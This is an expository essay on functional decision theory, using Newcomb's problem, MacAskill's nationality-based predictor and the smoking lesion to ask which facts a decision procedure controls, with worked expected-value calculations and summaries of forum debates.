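# What a decision procedure controls: functional decision theory and traits an agent cannot choose

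## A predictor who looks only at nationality

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice and a rival to the two leading ones, causal and evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory*. They argue that an agent should think of her decision as the output of a mathematical function, the rule that turns her beliefs and goals into a choice. She should ask which output would go with the best outcome, rather than which physical act would turn out best.

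In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) used a short thought experiment about nationality to criticize FDT. A predictor fills a box with money or leaves it empty, depending on whether the person about to open it is Scottish or English. The predictor does this because Scots tend to make one choice and the English another. MacAskill argued that FDT leads to an answer here that its own supporters should find unwelcome. A commenter under the post replied that the answer is correct, since nobody's way of deciding controls where she comes from. The general question behind the disagreement is which facts a way of deciding controls, and how anyone could tell.

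### Newcomb's problem

MacAskill's case is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-box) or take both (two-box). Before she arrived, a predictor guessed her choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the guess was that she would one-box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The predictor has now left, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

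| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. But the box is usually full for people who one-box and empty for people who two-box, so one-boxers leave with more money.

Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe the predictor only as highly reliable. With these payoffs, though, one-boxers do better on average than two-boxers as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. MacAskill relies on this low threshold. A predictor who does slightly better than chance is enough for a Newcomb problem, and a rough clue about a person can make a predictor that accurate.

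### Three ways to suppose an act

Supporters of all three theories agree on the arithmetic. The agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability on the supposition that she takes a given option, and adds up:

EU(a) = Σ P(o, supposing a) × U(o)

Here a is the option, o ranges over the outcomes, and U(o) is how much the agent values outcome o, which in these problems is its dollar amount. The decision theories differ on what "supposing a" means.

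Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would give her the best evidence of good outcomes. Learning that she had one-boxed would make it 99% likely that the million is there, so one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Learning that she had two-boxed would leave a 1% chance of the million, so two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore one-boxes.

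Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that she should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Nothing she does now can change the prediction. Let p be her probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so she two-boxes. A predictor who can follow that reasoning will have left the box empty, and she will typically get $1,000. Causal decision theorists know this, and their standard defence is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, which is bad luck for rational people but not an argument against them.

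According to functional decision theory, she should choose the output of her decision procedure that would go with the best outcome. A decision procedure is a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations as input and returns a choice as output. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) likewise contrast functional decision theory with the older theories, on which an agent considers her physical act rather than her procedure's output.

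The distinction would make no difference if only one thing ever computed the function. But on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a predictor who has worked out what the agent will do has a representation of her decision procedure, like a second calculator doing the same sum. Had the procedure returned "two-box", the predictor's version would very probably have returned it too. So the agent's act and the contents of the box both vary with the output, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, though for a different reason than under EDT, so she one-boxes.

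### Arrows and interventions

The difference between these theories is easiest to see on a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. If a path of arrows leads from variable A to variable B, then B is downstream of A and A is upstream of B. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition (the sort of chooser she is) to her act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the box. Arrows also run from the act and the box to the payoff, but no path leads from the act to the box.

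An intervention sets one variable of the model directly and recomputes only the variables downstream of it. Yudkowsky and Soares take this method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Under CDT, an agent supposes an act by intervening on it. When she sets her act to "one-box", the payoff changes, but the box, the prediction and the predisposition stay the same. Under EDT, she conditions on the act instead, which updates the probabilities of upstream variables as well as downstream ones. Learning that she one-boxes makes it more likely that she had a one-boxing predisposition all along, and therefore that the box is full.

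The two operations also give different results in simpler cases. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who must pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Anyone who learned that she took the $1 would guess that she had a good reason; perhaps a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if we keep the situation as it is and set only her choice to the $1 bill, there is no such man, and she ends up $99 worse off than if she had taken the $100.

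For FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares keep Pearl's intervention but apply it to a different node. They replace the predisposition with a node for the output of the agent's decision procedure, which has arrows to the act and to the prediction. The agent intervenes on that node, so the contents of the box are now downstream of the intervention. On Newcomb's problem, then, causal and functional decision theorists differ only in which node they set.

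An intervention changes the model in the agent's head and leaves the boxes as they are. She sets the output to "two-box" in that model to work out what to expect. Her answer is only as good as the arrows in her graph, which is a weakness for FDT. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has given a comparable account for the arrows that lead out of a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

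### A different kind of predictor

MacAskill keeps the boxes and the payoffs the same but changes how the predictor predicts. In his case, Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. A Scottish agent therefore finds the million in the opaque box, while an English agent finds that box empty. MacAskill gives the case in a single sentence, alongside two similar ones. In one, the predictor knows how the agent has acted before. In the other, the predictor has painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour, knowing that she will struggle to leave it. He does not say how strong the national tendencies are, nor does he say where they come from, which turns out to matter.

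EDT counts every correlation between an act and an outcome, while CDT counts only those that the act causes. FDT counts the same ones as CDT, plus those that run through the output of the agent's decision procedure. The predictor in the nationality case neither runs that procedure nor has a representation of it, so the agent's choice and the money are merely correlated. An agent who follows FDT therefore ignores the correlation and takes both boxes. MacAskill objects that the attraction of one-boxing was supposed to be the reason for wanting FDT.

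MacAskill saw that a defender of functional decision theory might accept two-boxing here. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, suggested this to him. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation or guessed some other way.

People are still arguing about this. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, published in June 2026, attacks the theory and recommends MacAskill's post to readers who want a more measured case against it. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, published a few days later, sketches a variant meant to avoid objections from MacAskill and another critic, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz.

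### Three questions inside one reply

Several commenters agreed with MacAskill that FDT leads to two-boxing in this case but denied that this is embarrassing for the theory. One wrote that "neither my actions nor my abstract decision procedure controls whether or not I'm Scottish", and concluded that one-boxing yields less and is a mistake. This commenter thought FDT was motivated by the hope of winning, not by attachment to one-boxing for its own sake. Another thought the case counted in FDT's favour and would have worried if the theory had led to one-boxing.

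The first commenter then tentatively added that one-boxing might be right after all if Scots in this story are known for following FDT.

That exception is the most interesting part of the reply, because it gives the agent no more control over her nationality. Even in a Scotland full of functional decision theorists, a Scot's decision procedure does not make her Scottish. So if one-boxing can become right there, her lack of control over her nationality cannot be the whole reason for two-boxing elsewhere. The reply conflates three questions that need separate answers.

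The act does not control the trait, and nobody in the dispute thinks it does. People sometimes change their nationality, but taking a box does not change it, and the predictor has already looked. If nationality belongs anywhere on the graph relative to the act, it is upstream, so intervening on the act does not affect it.

Even if the act does not control the trait, the procedure's output might. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the act has no influence on the prediction, but according to functional decision theorists the output does make a difference to it. FDT depends on this distinction, and the commenter ignores it by writing "neither … nor". The claim about the procedure needs its own support, some reason to think that no path leads from the output to the trait. This is easy to believe for nationality, since whether a child is born in Glasgow or Leeds does not depend on anyone first computing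 what she would do with two boxes. It is much harder to say in general what would count as such a path.

The agent's nationality matters to her only because the predictor goes by it. What is in the opaque box depends on both her nationality and which nationality the predictor pays. The commenter's remark covers only the first, so there can be an exception involving the second. The predictor pays Scots because Scots one-box. Suppose they one-box because they all run the same procedure that the agent is running now. If that procedure had returned "two-box", she would still be Scottish, but Scots would have been known as two-boxers, the predictor would have had no reason to pay them, and her box would be empty instead of holding the million.

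To get from "my procedure does not control my nationality" to "I should take both boxes," the agent also needs the premise that her procedure's output could affect the opaque box's contents only through her nationality. That premise looks fairly safe in the case as MacAskill describes it. He mentions a tendency among Scots, and a population can have a tendency for many reasons unrelated to how this particular agent decides. If the premise holds, she should take both boxes, because the other box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds.

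Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered a simpler test. The agent should one-box if the predictor uses features she can control, and two-box if it uses features she cannot control, such as being English or Scottish. This is good advice as a first approximation, but the test only classifies the agent's features, while the exception about Scotland concerns the predictor's rule for interpreting them.

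### An order for answering them

The same three questions come up whenever a predictor relies on a gene, a birthplace or some other trait that the agent's choices do not cause. They are easier to answer in stages.

1. Say what it is for a fact to depend on a procedure's output, as opposed to being an effect of the act or merely going along with it.
2. Draw the model, with separate nodes for the trait, the output, the act and the money, and work out the expected values from the arrows.
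3. Ask what the predictor's evidence is evidence of. A working model of the agent's reasoning calls for different arrows than a sign that happens to go with one choice.
4. Find out who else runs the same procedure. The exception about Scotland stands or falls here.
5. Check that the supposition makes sense. A mathematical function returns what it returns, so "if it had returned something else" begins with an "if" that could not have been true.
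6. See whether the agent already knows the fact in question, or whether her own existence hangs on it.
7. Only then ask whether "control" is the right word for whatever dependence is left, given that earlier events may have settled her choice before she began to think about it.

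## How functional decision theory says what depends on a decision

FDT uses subjunctive dependence where CDT uses causation. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If someone types 6288 + 1048 into each and one displays 7336, an onlooker can be fairly sure that the other does too, because both displays depend on the same sum, even though no signal has passed between the calculators and neither depends on the other.

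The onlooker could be wrong if she misreads a display or a cosmic ray strikes a circuit. Such errors weaken the link between the displays but don't destroy it. The same is true of Newcomb's predictor, whose model of the agent gives the same output as the agent except when the model errs.

Two calculators can agree without any obvious common cause. Any two on Earth owe their existence to many of the same events, so Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine one on the far side of the universe, whose alien makers worked out arithmetic on their own. Its display would match too. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what sort of thing a function is.

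Ordinary causation counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down whatever it displays. She would have written something else if it had displayed something else, so her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Read strictly, the definition does not cover her, because she does no arithmetic. But the example shows that the dependence is meant to continue along a causal chain. FDT needs this because the money in a box can depend on a decision even though the box does no arithmetic either. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) mentions that causation can also produce the relation when one person solves an equation and tells someone else the answer.

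For contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the Paris calculator is pink and that one in Tokyo happens to be pink too. Neither colour depends on the other. If the scribe had picked a green calculator instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

The nationality case resembles the pink calculators, except that if Scots tend to one-box, the reason is presumably something about Scotland and not coincidence. But a correlation can have an explanation that doesn't involve anyone's decision procedure. The standard example is the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer.

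### Why the output needs a node of its own

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) argues for "logical" dependence with an example that involves no boxes or choices, which addresses the suspicion that the notion was invented to get the million. A calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both about to multiply 123 by 456. An observer knows the exact physical state of each at the start, but she has not done the multiplication. By the usual rules for causal graphs, once she knows everything upstream of the two displays, her remaining uncertainty about one should be uncorrelated with her remaining uncertainty about the other. Yet when she learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she concludes that the Venus calculator does too.

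A leftover correlation usually means that the graph is missing a common factor. All the physical factors are already in it, so the missing factor must be the answer to the multiplication. Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the answer, with an arrow to each display. The node behaves like a hidden cause. If two calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, the observer would infer the likely answer from the displays and conclude that the third calculator had a fault.

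The argument establishes that someone who has not yet worked out a result needs a place for it among her beliefs, and that other beliefs will depend on it. It doesn't follow that she can sensibly ask what the displays would show if 123 times 456 were a different number, and FDT requires questions of that kind.

Others had come close to the same idea. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagined a universe in two matching halves, with his double in the other half. If he wanted a bird killed there, he had only to throw a stone at the matching bird here. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as effective as ordinary causing. In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) tried to show that choice, and reasoning about what would happen if one took a given action, can exist in a wholly mechanical universe. He applied this account to Newcomb's problem and to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which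 each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. On his view, one player's cooperation can entail the other's without causing it.

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described what depends on a decision in terms of computer programs. Let S be the program that makes an agent's decisions and X everything the agent remembers and perceives. If S, given X, returns Y instead of Z, any larger program that uses S as a component will receive Y. Dai called these effects the computational consequences of the choice. Another program may use different code that always gives the same answer as S. Its behaviour will change too, and Dai called this a logical consequence. Dai also included code that matches S only on some inputs, or that returns only the first binary digit of S's answer. This is broader than the definition in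 Yudkowsky and Soares, which refers to two systems computing the same function.

Dai treats the physical universe as one very large program that contains S, perhaps in several places. The agent looks for those places and picks the output that makes the whole program run best. To work out the consequences of each output, she uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine", Dai's placeholder for a method that nobody had.

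In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) built the idea into causal networks and represented the decision-maker herself as a computation. Yudkowsky and Soares list this work, along with that of Drescher and Dai, among the forerunners of FDT.

### The rule in symbols

Yudkowsky and Soares write causal and functional decision theory as two almost identical formulas:

CDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

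FDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's set of probabilities, G is her graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. The letter a stands for an option, such as one-boxing. V is the value of the outcome, in dollars here, and E(V | …) is the probability-weighted average of V in the scenario described after the bar. "Do" marks an intervention on the variable in brackets. The variables ACT and OBS stand for what the agent's body does and what she observes.

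In the second formula, FDT(P, G, x) is the answer on the left side, and on the right it names a variable in the agent's model that stands for whatever the procedure returns given those inputs. The formula isn't circular, because the agent can use the name before she knows the value, just as anyone can write "the sum of 6288 and 1048" before adding. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a procedure can contain an accurate description of itself, so the self-reference causes no problem.

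The formulas differ in what the agent sets. Under CDT she sets a physical event, such as the movement of her hand, while under FDT she sets a mathematical fact, namely what a certain function returns for a certain input. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between tokens and types. If the word "the" appears on a page thirty times, the page contains thirty tokens of one type. An agent's act is a token of her procedure's output, and a prediction made by running the procedure is another. CDT has her change only the token that is her own act, while FDT has her change the type and therefore every token of it.

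Yudkowsky and Soares think that changing only the token produces a bad hypothetical. It is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. When a CDT agent facing a perfect predictor asks what would have happened had she chosen otherwise, she always imagines the predictor making a mistake.

A causal decision theorist can reasonably reply that an intervention is supposed to cut the act off from its usual causes, because this shows what the act itself contributes. It is also possible, in the ordinary sense, for a predictor to make a mistake, but not for a function to return something other than what it does return.

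A commenter on *What Program Are You*, a post from October 2009, explained the problem with conditioning on the output instead of intervening on it. Someone who observed a copy of her own decision mechanism choosing option 2 could infer that option 2 was better, along with whatever facts about the world would make it so. If she only supposes that the mechanism chooses option 2, she should not draw that conclusion, or every option would look good as soon as she considered it. Intervening on the output blocks the inference because it leaves everything upstream of that node unchanged.

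### What an observation does

CDT and FDT also handle observations differently. Under CDT, the agent updates her probabilities on an observation before she compares her options. Under FDT, the observation determines which node she sets. If she sees x, she sets the node for what her procedure returns on seeing x.

Suppose an agent reads her nationality from her passport just before she chooses. Her graph has one node for what her decision procedure returns when the passport is Scottish and another for what it returns when the passport is English. If her passport is Scottish, she sets the first node, and the second keeps its value unless the graph links the two.

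Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, which assigns a choice to every observation she might make, and then makes the choice it assigns to what she did observe. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents, so they use the simpler version in their examples.

### Newcomb's problem, arrow by arrow

Yudkowsky and Soares work through Newcomb's problem with two agents, Carl, who follows CDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

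Carl sets his act to "one-box" and follows the arrows out of that node. They lead only to his payoff, so his probability p that the box is full doesn't change. The same holds when he sets his act to "two-box".

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing for every value of p. If Carl is 99% sure that the box is full, he expects $991,000 from two-boxing and $990,000 from one-boxing. If he is 99% sure that it is empty, he expects $11,000 and $10,000. The second case is the realistic one, because both Carl and the predictor can foresee that he will two-box.

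Fiona sets the output of her procedure to "one-box". One arrow leads from that output to her act, which becomes "one-box". Another leads to the prediction, which becomes "one-box" with 99% probability, and a third leads from the prediction to the box. Her expected payoff is again $990,000.

When she sets the output to "two-box", her act and the prediction again both depend on it. The box is then full only if the predictor made a mistake, so her expected payoff is $11,000.

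| What the agent sets | Chance that the box is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Carl: act to "one-box" | p | p × $1,000,000 |
| Carl: act to "two-box" | p | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Fiona: output to "one-box" | 99% | $990,000 |
| Fiona: output to "two-box" | 1% | $11,000 |

(At one point, in the calculation for EDT, Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing. The correct figure is $990,000.)

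Fiona is nearly certain that she will one-box, so she is about 99% sure that the million is already there. She still doesn't take the extra $1,000, because her confidence about the box rests on her procedure returning "one-box". To consider taking both boxes, she has to suppose that it returned "two-box", and under that supposition the box is probably empty. She thinks that if her procedure's output had been different, a good prediction of it would have been different too, without any signal travelling back in time to the predictor.

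Carl will object that the box is sealed and its contents are already fixed. He and Fiona have both calculated correctly from their own graphs, so they can't settle their disagreement by checking the arithmetic. They disagree about whether the arrow in Fiona's graph from the output to the prediction should guide a choice.

An agent who follows EDT gets the same two figures as Fiona, but her method is less secure because she has to condition on each act, and she cannot condition on an act to which she gives zero probability. If she were certain from the start that she would two-box, she could not evaluate one-boxing, so she would two-box. Carl and Fiona avoid this problem because they can set a node to any value, however sure they are of what they will do.

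The three theories agree in most everyday decisions. They can disagree only when something is correlated with the agent's act but not caused by it.

### The downstream test

By these calculations, a decision procedure can affect a fact if and only if the fact lies downstream of the procedure's output node. The path from the node to the fact may include both logical and causal arrows. In Newcomb's problem, a logical arrow leads from the output to the prediction, and a causal arrow leads from the prediction to the box's contents.

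*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a post from August 2009, has an early version of this rule. The agent draws no new conclusions about anything upstream of her output, whether physical or logical, but recomputes everything downstream of it, even facts she already knows.

The output can affect anything downstream of it, and the probabilities determine how much, if at all. If the predictor's model were right only half the time, the box would still be downstream of the output, but setting the output would not change the chance that the box was full.

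The test is easy to apply once someone has drawn the graph's arrows. In the nationality case, the agent would look for a path from the output to her nationality and, separately, a path from the output to the money.

### Where the arrows come from

The FDT formula takes the graph G as an input, so the theory doesn't produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to avoid the graph, and they first write a version with an operator called "true", which would take any logical statement and adjust all of the agent's beliefs to the scenario where it holds. But it is unclear how to define this operator, so they require the graph instead. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss one approach that uses graphs and another in which the agent searches for proofs about what would follow from each choice.

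CDT also takes its graph as an input, so it is a little unfair to criticize only FDT for needing one. But a causal decision theorist who doubts an arrow in the graph can often test it with an experiment. FDT's arrows from a function's output can't be tested this way, because nobody can change what a function returns.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* offers partial help. In a note, Levinstein and Soares suggest that an agent can infer some of the dependencies from her own conditional probabilities. They also say that if she is unsure which graph is right, she can calculate the expected value of each option under every candidate graph and weight the results by how likely she thinks each graph is.

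This has a surprising consequence in Newcomb's problem. Say that the agent gives probability q to Fiona's graph, in which the prediction depends on her output. She gives the rest to a graph in which the predictor goes by something unconnected with it. If Fiona's graph is right, one-boxing gains her $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000. If the other graph is right, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is better overall when

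q × $979,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

which holds whenever q is greater than 1/980, or about 0.1%. With stakes as lopsided as these, a faint suspicion that the predictor is modelling her is enough to make FDT recommend one box. In MacAskill's nationality case the predictor knows only where she comes from, and that stipulation has to carry a lot of weight. An agent who only believed it, with 99% confidence, and thought that otherwise she was facing Fiona's predictor, should leave the $1,000 behind.

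Levinstein and Soares are fairly liberal about when to draw an arrow. In one of their problems, Death predicts which city a man will be in tomorrow, and they suggest that Death might look him up in an appointment book. Death would then know nothing about how the man reasons, but they still draw the arrow. They argue that if the man takes the book to be a reliable guide to where he will be, then the entry depends on his procedure, and it reads "Damascus" because the procedure returns "stay". This may well be right, but it goes beyond two systems computing the same function, since a book computes nothing and the problem doesn't specify how the entry got there.

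### A dispute over the definition

In *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, Casper defends FDT but thinks the original definition is too narrow. The definition works well when the predictor runs the agent's own program. But a predictor could also watch how an agent behaves, perhaps in other problems like Newcomb's, and guess better than chance without knowing what function she computes. One of MacAskill's variants has such a predictor, who knows how the agent has acted before. Casper argues that the definition excludes predictors of this kind but should include them.

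He proposed instead that a predictor depends on an agent to the extent that the predictions rest on correlations that "cannot be confounded by my choice of what source code A runs". Here A is the agent, and "my" refers to an imagined designer who chooses her program before she meets the predictor. Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people one-box, 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. The designer can give a brown-eyed agent a program that always two-boxes, and the predictor will still fill her box. The choice of program breaks the correlation, so the correlation doesn't count. If the predictor goes by the agent's past behaviour instead, a different program would have produced different behaviour and so a different prediction.

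Heighn, a writer on the forum LessWrong, replied that the original definition already covers past behaviour. In Heighn's example, the predictor has watched the agent play Newcomb's game 100 times and predicts one-boxing if she one-boxed in more than half of those games. Although the predictor runs no model of her, the same decision procedure produced her choice each time, and those choices caused the prediction. If the procedure returns "one-box", it did so in the earlier games too, so the predictor has filled the box.

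The example of the scribe in Paris supports Heighn. She computes nothing, but what she writes depends on the sum because she copies it from a machine that does the computing. A predictor with a record of the agent's choices is in much the same position. Casper accepted most of this and said he had been criticising something closer to MacAskill's account of the relation than to the original. He still thought his own version was more useful for an agent who can change her strategy from game to game.

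He has a point, as the formula for FDT shows. An agent who remembers 100 games has a different input from one who remembers three. Strictly, her earlier choices were outputs of the same function for other inputs, each with its own node. Setting today's node changes the record only if the graph ties the nodes together, or if she is choosing a whole policy. This matters in a case from Heighn's own post, where an agent could one-box in slightly more than half of her games and two-box in the rest. The predictor would keep filling the box, and her average winnings would approach $1,000,500. To play this way, her procedure has to treat some games differently from others, and then her choice in one game is weak evidence of her choice in the next. For today's choice to settle an earlier one, the same procedure must have been at work then, on the same question or one it treats in the same way.

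Casper's definition has a different problem because it relies on choosing a program. One commenter pointed out that FDT should apply to human beings, who have no control over their source code. Another objected that an agent following this kind of theory never chooses her algorithm, which is fixed, but determines what it returns. If a powerful being rewarded only those who decide by taking the first option in alphabetical order, it would be useful to have a program that decides that way, but that would not make alphabetical order a rational way to decide. Levinstein and Soares similarly write that FDT tells an agent which act to perform, not which algorithm to have.

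Another commenter put a further objection to Heighn, that the arrow from the function to the machine may point the wrong way, and it applies to every version. On this view, a brain does what its physics makes it do, and a function is just our description of what it would do with various inputs. The brain's behaviour would then determine which function it computes, not the reverse. Heighn answered that a brain does implement a decision procedure, and that the procedure determines what the body does. That reply seems safest for calculators, because their makers set out to build something that adds. Nobody built the human brain to match a function, so it is less clear that there is one definite function for Fiona to put in her graph.

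None of this changes the verdict on a predictor who looks only at passports. A passport office doesn't compute or record anyone's choice between boxes, and giving a Scot a different program would not change her nationality.

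## Placing an unchosen trait in the model of the problem

Yudkowsky and Soares work through a problem with the same structure, the smoking lesion, though they don't discuss nationality. In the problem's imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of people with the lesion develop fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. An agent who can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

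The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Smoking corresponds to two-boxing, refraining to one-boxing, and surviving to finding the million. An EDT agent therefore calculates the same expected values as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, and she refrains. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, replaces the lesion with a gene and objects that such an agent lets too much vary when she imagines smoking, including her own genes. By the same reasoning, she would give up coffee if some people were born with a gene that made them enjoy coffee and also made them prone to cancer, even though giving it up would not change whether she had the gene.

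Carl, the CDT agent, smokes. The lesion is upstream of his act, so setting the act doesn't change his chance of cancer. He can reuse his graph from Newcomb's problem with the labels changed. Fiona, who follows FDT, needs a new graph, because her graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from her procedure's output to the prediction, and the lesion doesn't depend on that output.

### One lesion, two procedures

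The lesion affects what the agent wants. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to an agent with the lesion and −$1 to an agent without it. Fiona's graph therefore has two output nodes, one for the choice she would make if she valued smoking at $1,000 and one for the choice she would make if she valued it at −$1. Yudkowsky and Soares treat these as the outputs of two procedures. The graph would look the same if they were the outputs of one rule given two inputs.

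Arrows lead from the lesion and both outputs to the act. The act matches the first output if the lesion is present and the second if it is absent. Another arrow leads from the lesion to the cancer. No arrow leads from either output to the lesion.

Suppose that Fiona has the smoker's goals. Oddly, she can't tell this by introspection, so she gives the lesion a probability p. She also gives probability q to the other procedure's returning "smoke". She then sets the output of the smoker's procedure, first to "smoke" and then to "refrain":

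EU(smoke) = p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

EU(refrain) = p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The first part of each line covers the case where she has the lesion. Her 1% chance of escaping cancer is worth $10,000, and she gets another $1,000 if the smoker's procedure returns "smoke". The second part covers the case where she doesn't have it. Her 99% chance of escaping cancer is then worth $990,000, and the other procedure determines whether she smokes. The second part is the same in both lines, so the total for smoking is higher by p × $1,000.

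If p were 20%, for example, smoking would be worth $794,200 to Fiona and refraining $794,000. The difference is $200 because her output affects her act only if she has the lesion. Carl sets the act itself, so his advantage from smoking is the full $1,000. The value of p is the same in both of Fiona's lines, which is what it means in the model for her procedure to have no control over the lesion.

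Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that people rarely have to choose without knowing their own desires, and they recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. Its graph is still a good pattern for other unchosen traits.

### No say in the procedure, some say in the act

The lesion determines which decision procedure Fiona has, and that procedure determines only its own output. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar distinction to answer the complaint that Newcomb's problem punishes people for being rational. They argue that even if an agent cannot choose her procedure, she can still choose what she does, because her weighing of the options is the procedure running.

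Being Scottish can therefore cause someone to one-box, if her Scottish upbringing gave her a certain way of thinking. One-boxing can still be her decision, and that decision doesn't affect whether she is Scottish.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a test, from Yudkowsky's earlier work, that separates the two kinds of case without any logical arrows. A CDT agent is offered two binding commitments: one to one-box in Newcomb's problem, which takes effect before the prediction, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She will eagerly accept the first because it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. She will refuse the second because it deprives her of a pleasure and does nothing for her health. A commitment to one-box in the nationality case, signed the day before the predictor looks her up, would be as useless as the commitment not to smoke.

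A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still two-box in Newcomb's problem, because it is too late to sign anything by the time she chooses. But she can't say that the lesion and the predictor differ only in name.

The distinction also matters for what Yudkowsky and Soares call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They think FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all fair problems. A predictor who scanned Carl's brain and fined him for following CDT would be unfair to him. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor pays anyone who predictably one-boxes, whatever her reasons.

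The nationality case is not fair by this standard, because a Scot finds the million and an English person doesn't, whatever either of them does in front of the boxes. Read strictly, the definition also excludes the smoking lesion, where survival depends mostly on the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless count that problem in FDT's favour. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that doing best in a class of problems nobody has defined is a weak argument for a theory. Demski conceded in the comments that the original paper should have included a simple setting with an exact definition.

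Whatever the right definition, nobody can judge a decision theory in the nationality case by how rich its followers are. If FDT were more popular in England than in Scotland, its followers would be poorer than average because most of them were English. A useful comparison has to be between people of the same nationality.

### The nationality case in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative, not MacAskill's. Suppose there are as many Scots as English people, that 90% of Scots and 10% of the English one-box, and that the predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and nobody else.

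A path leads from the agent's nationality through the predictor to the opaque box. Nationality also has some influence on the act, since Scots one-box more often. The output of her decision procedure has an arrow to the act, and the act and the box each have an arrow to the payoff. No path leads from the output to her nationality or to the box.

Nationality could influence the act in many ways. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in diet, church, reading and bowling skill. The predictor is right 80% of the time, and the townspeople don't know which of these differences it uses. Neal, a statistician who defends CDT in such cases, argues that two-boxing is best whatever the causal links are, and so is best for someone who doesn't know them. A functional decision theorist would make an exception if the townspeople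 choose alike because they run the same procedure.

If that link is absent, one-boxing is worth s × $1,000,000, where s is the agent's probability that she is Scottish, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. At s = 50%, the figures are $500,000 and $501,000. Unlike Fiona in the smoking lesion problem, the agent knows that she wants money and knows how she is reasoning, so one output node is enough, and setting it sets her act. Carl gets the same result by setting his act directly.

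If an EDT agent doesn't know her nationality, she conditions on her act instead, and she one-boxes. Out of 100 Scots and 100 English people, 90 Scots and 10 English people one-box, and the rest two-box. If she learned that she had one-boxed, she would be 90% sure that she was Scottish, so one-boxing is worth $900,000. If she learned that she had two-boxed, she would be only 10% sure, so two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

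| | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| CDT or FDT, with probability s of being Scottish | s × $1,000,000 | s × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| EDT, ignorant of her nationality | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| EDT, certain that she is Scottish | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
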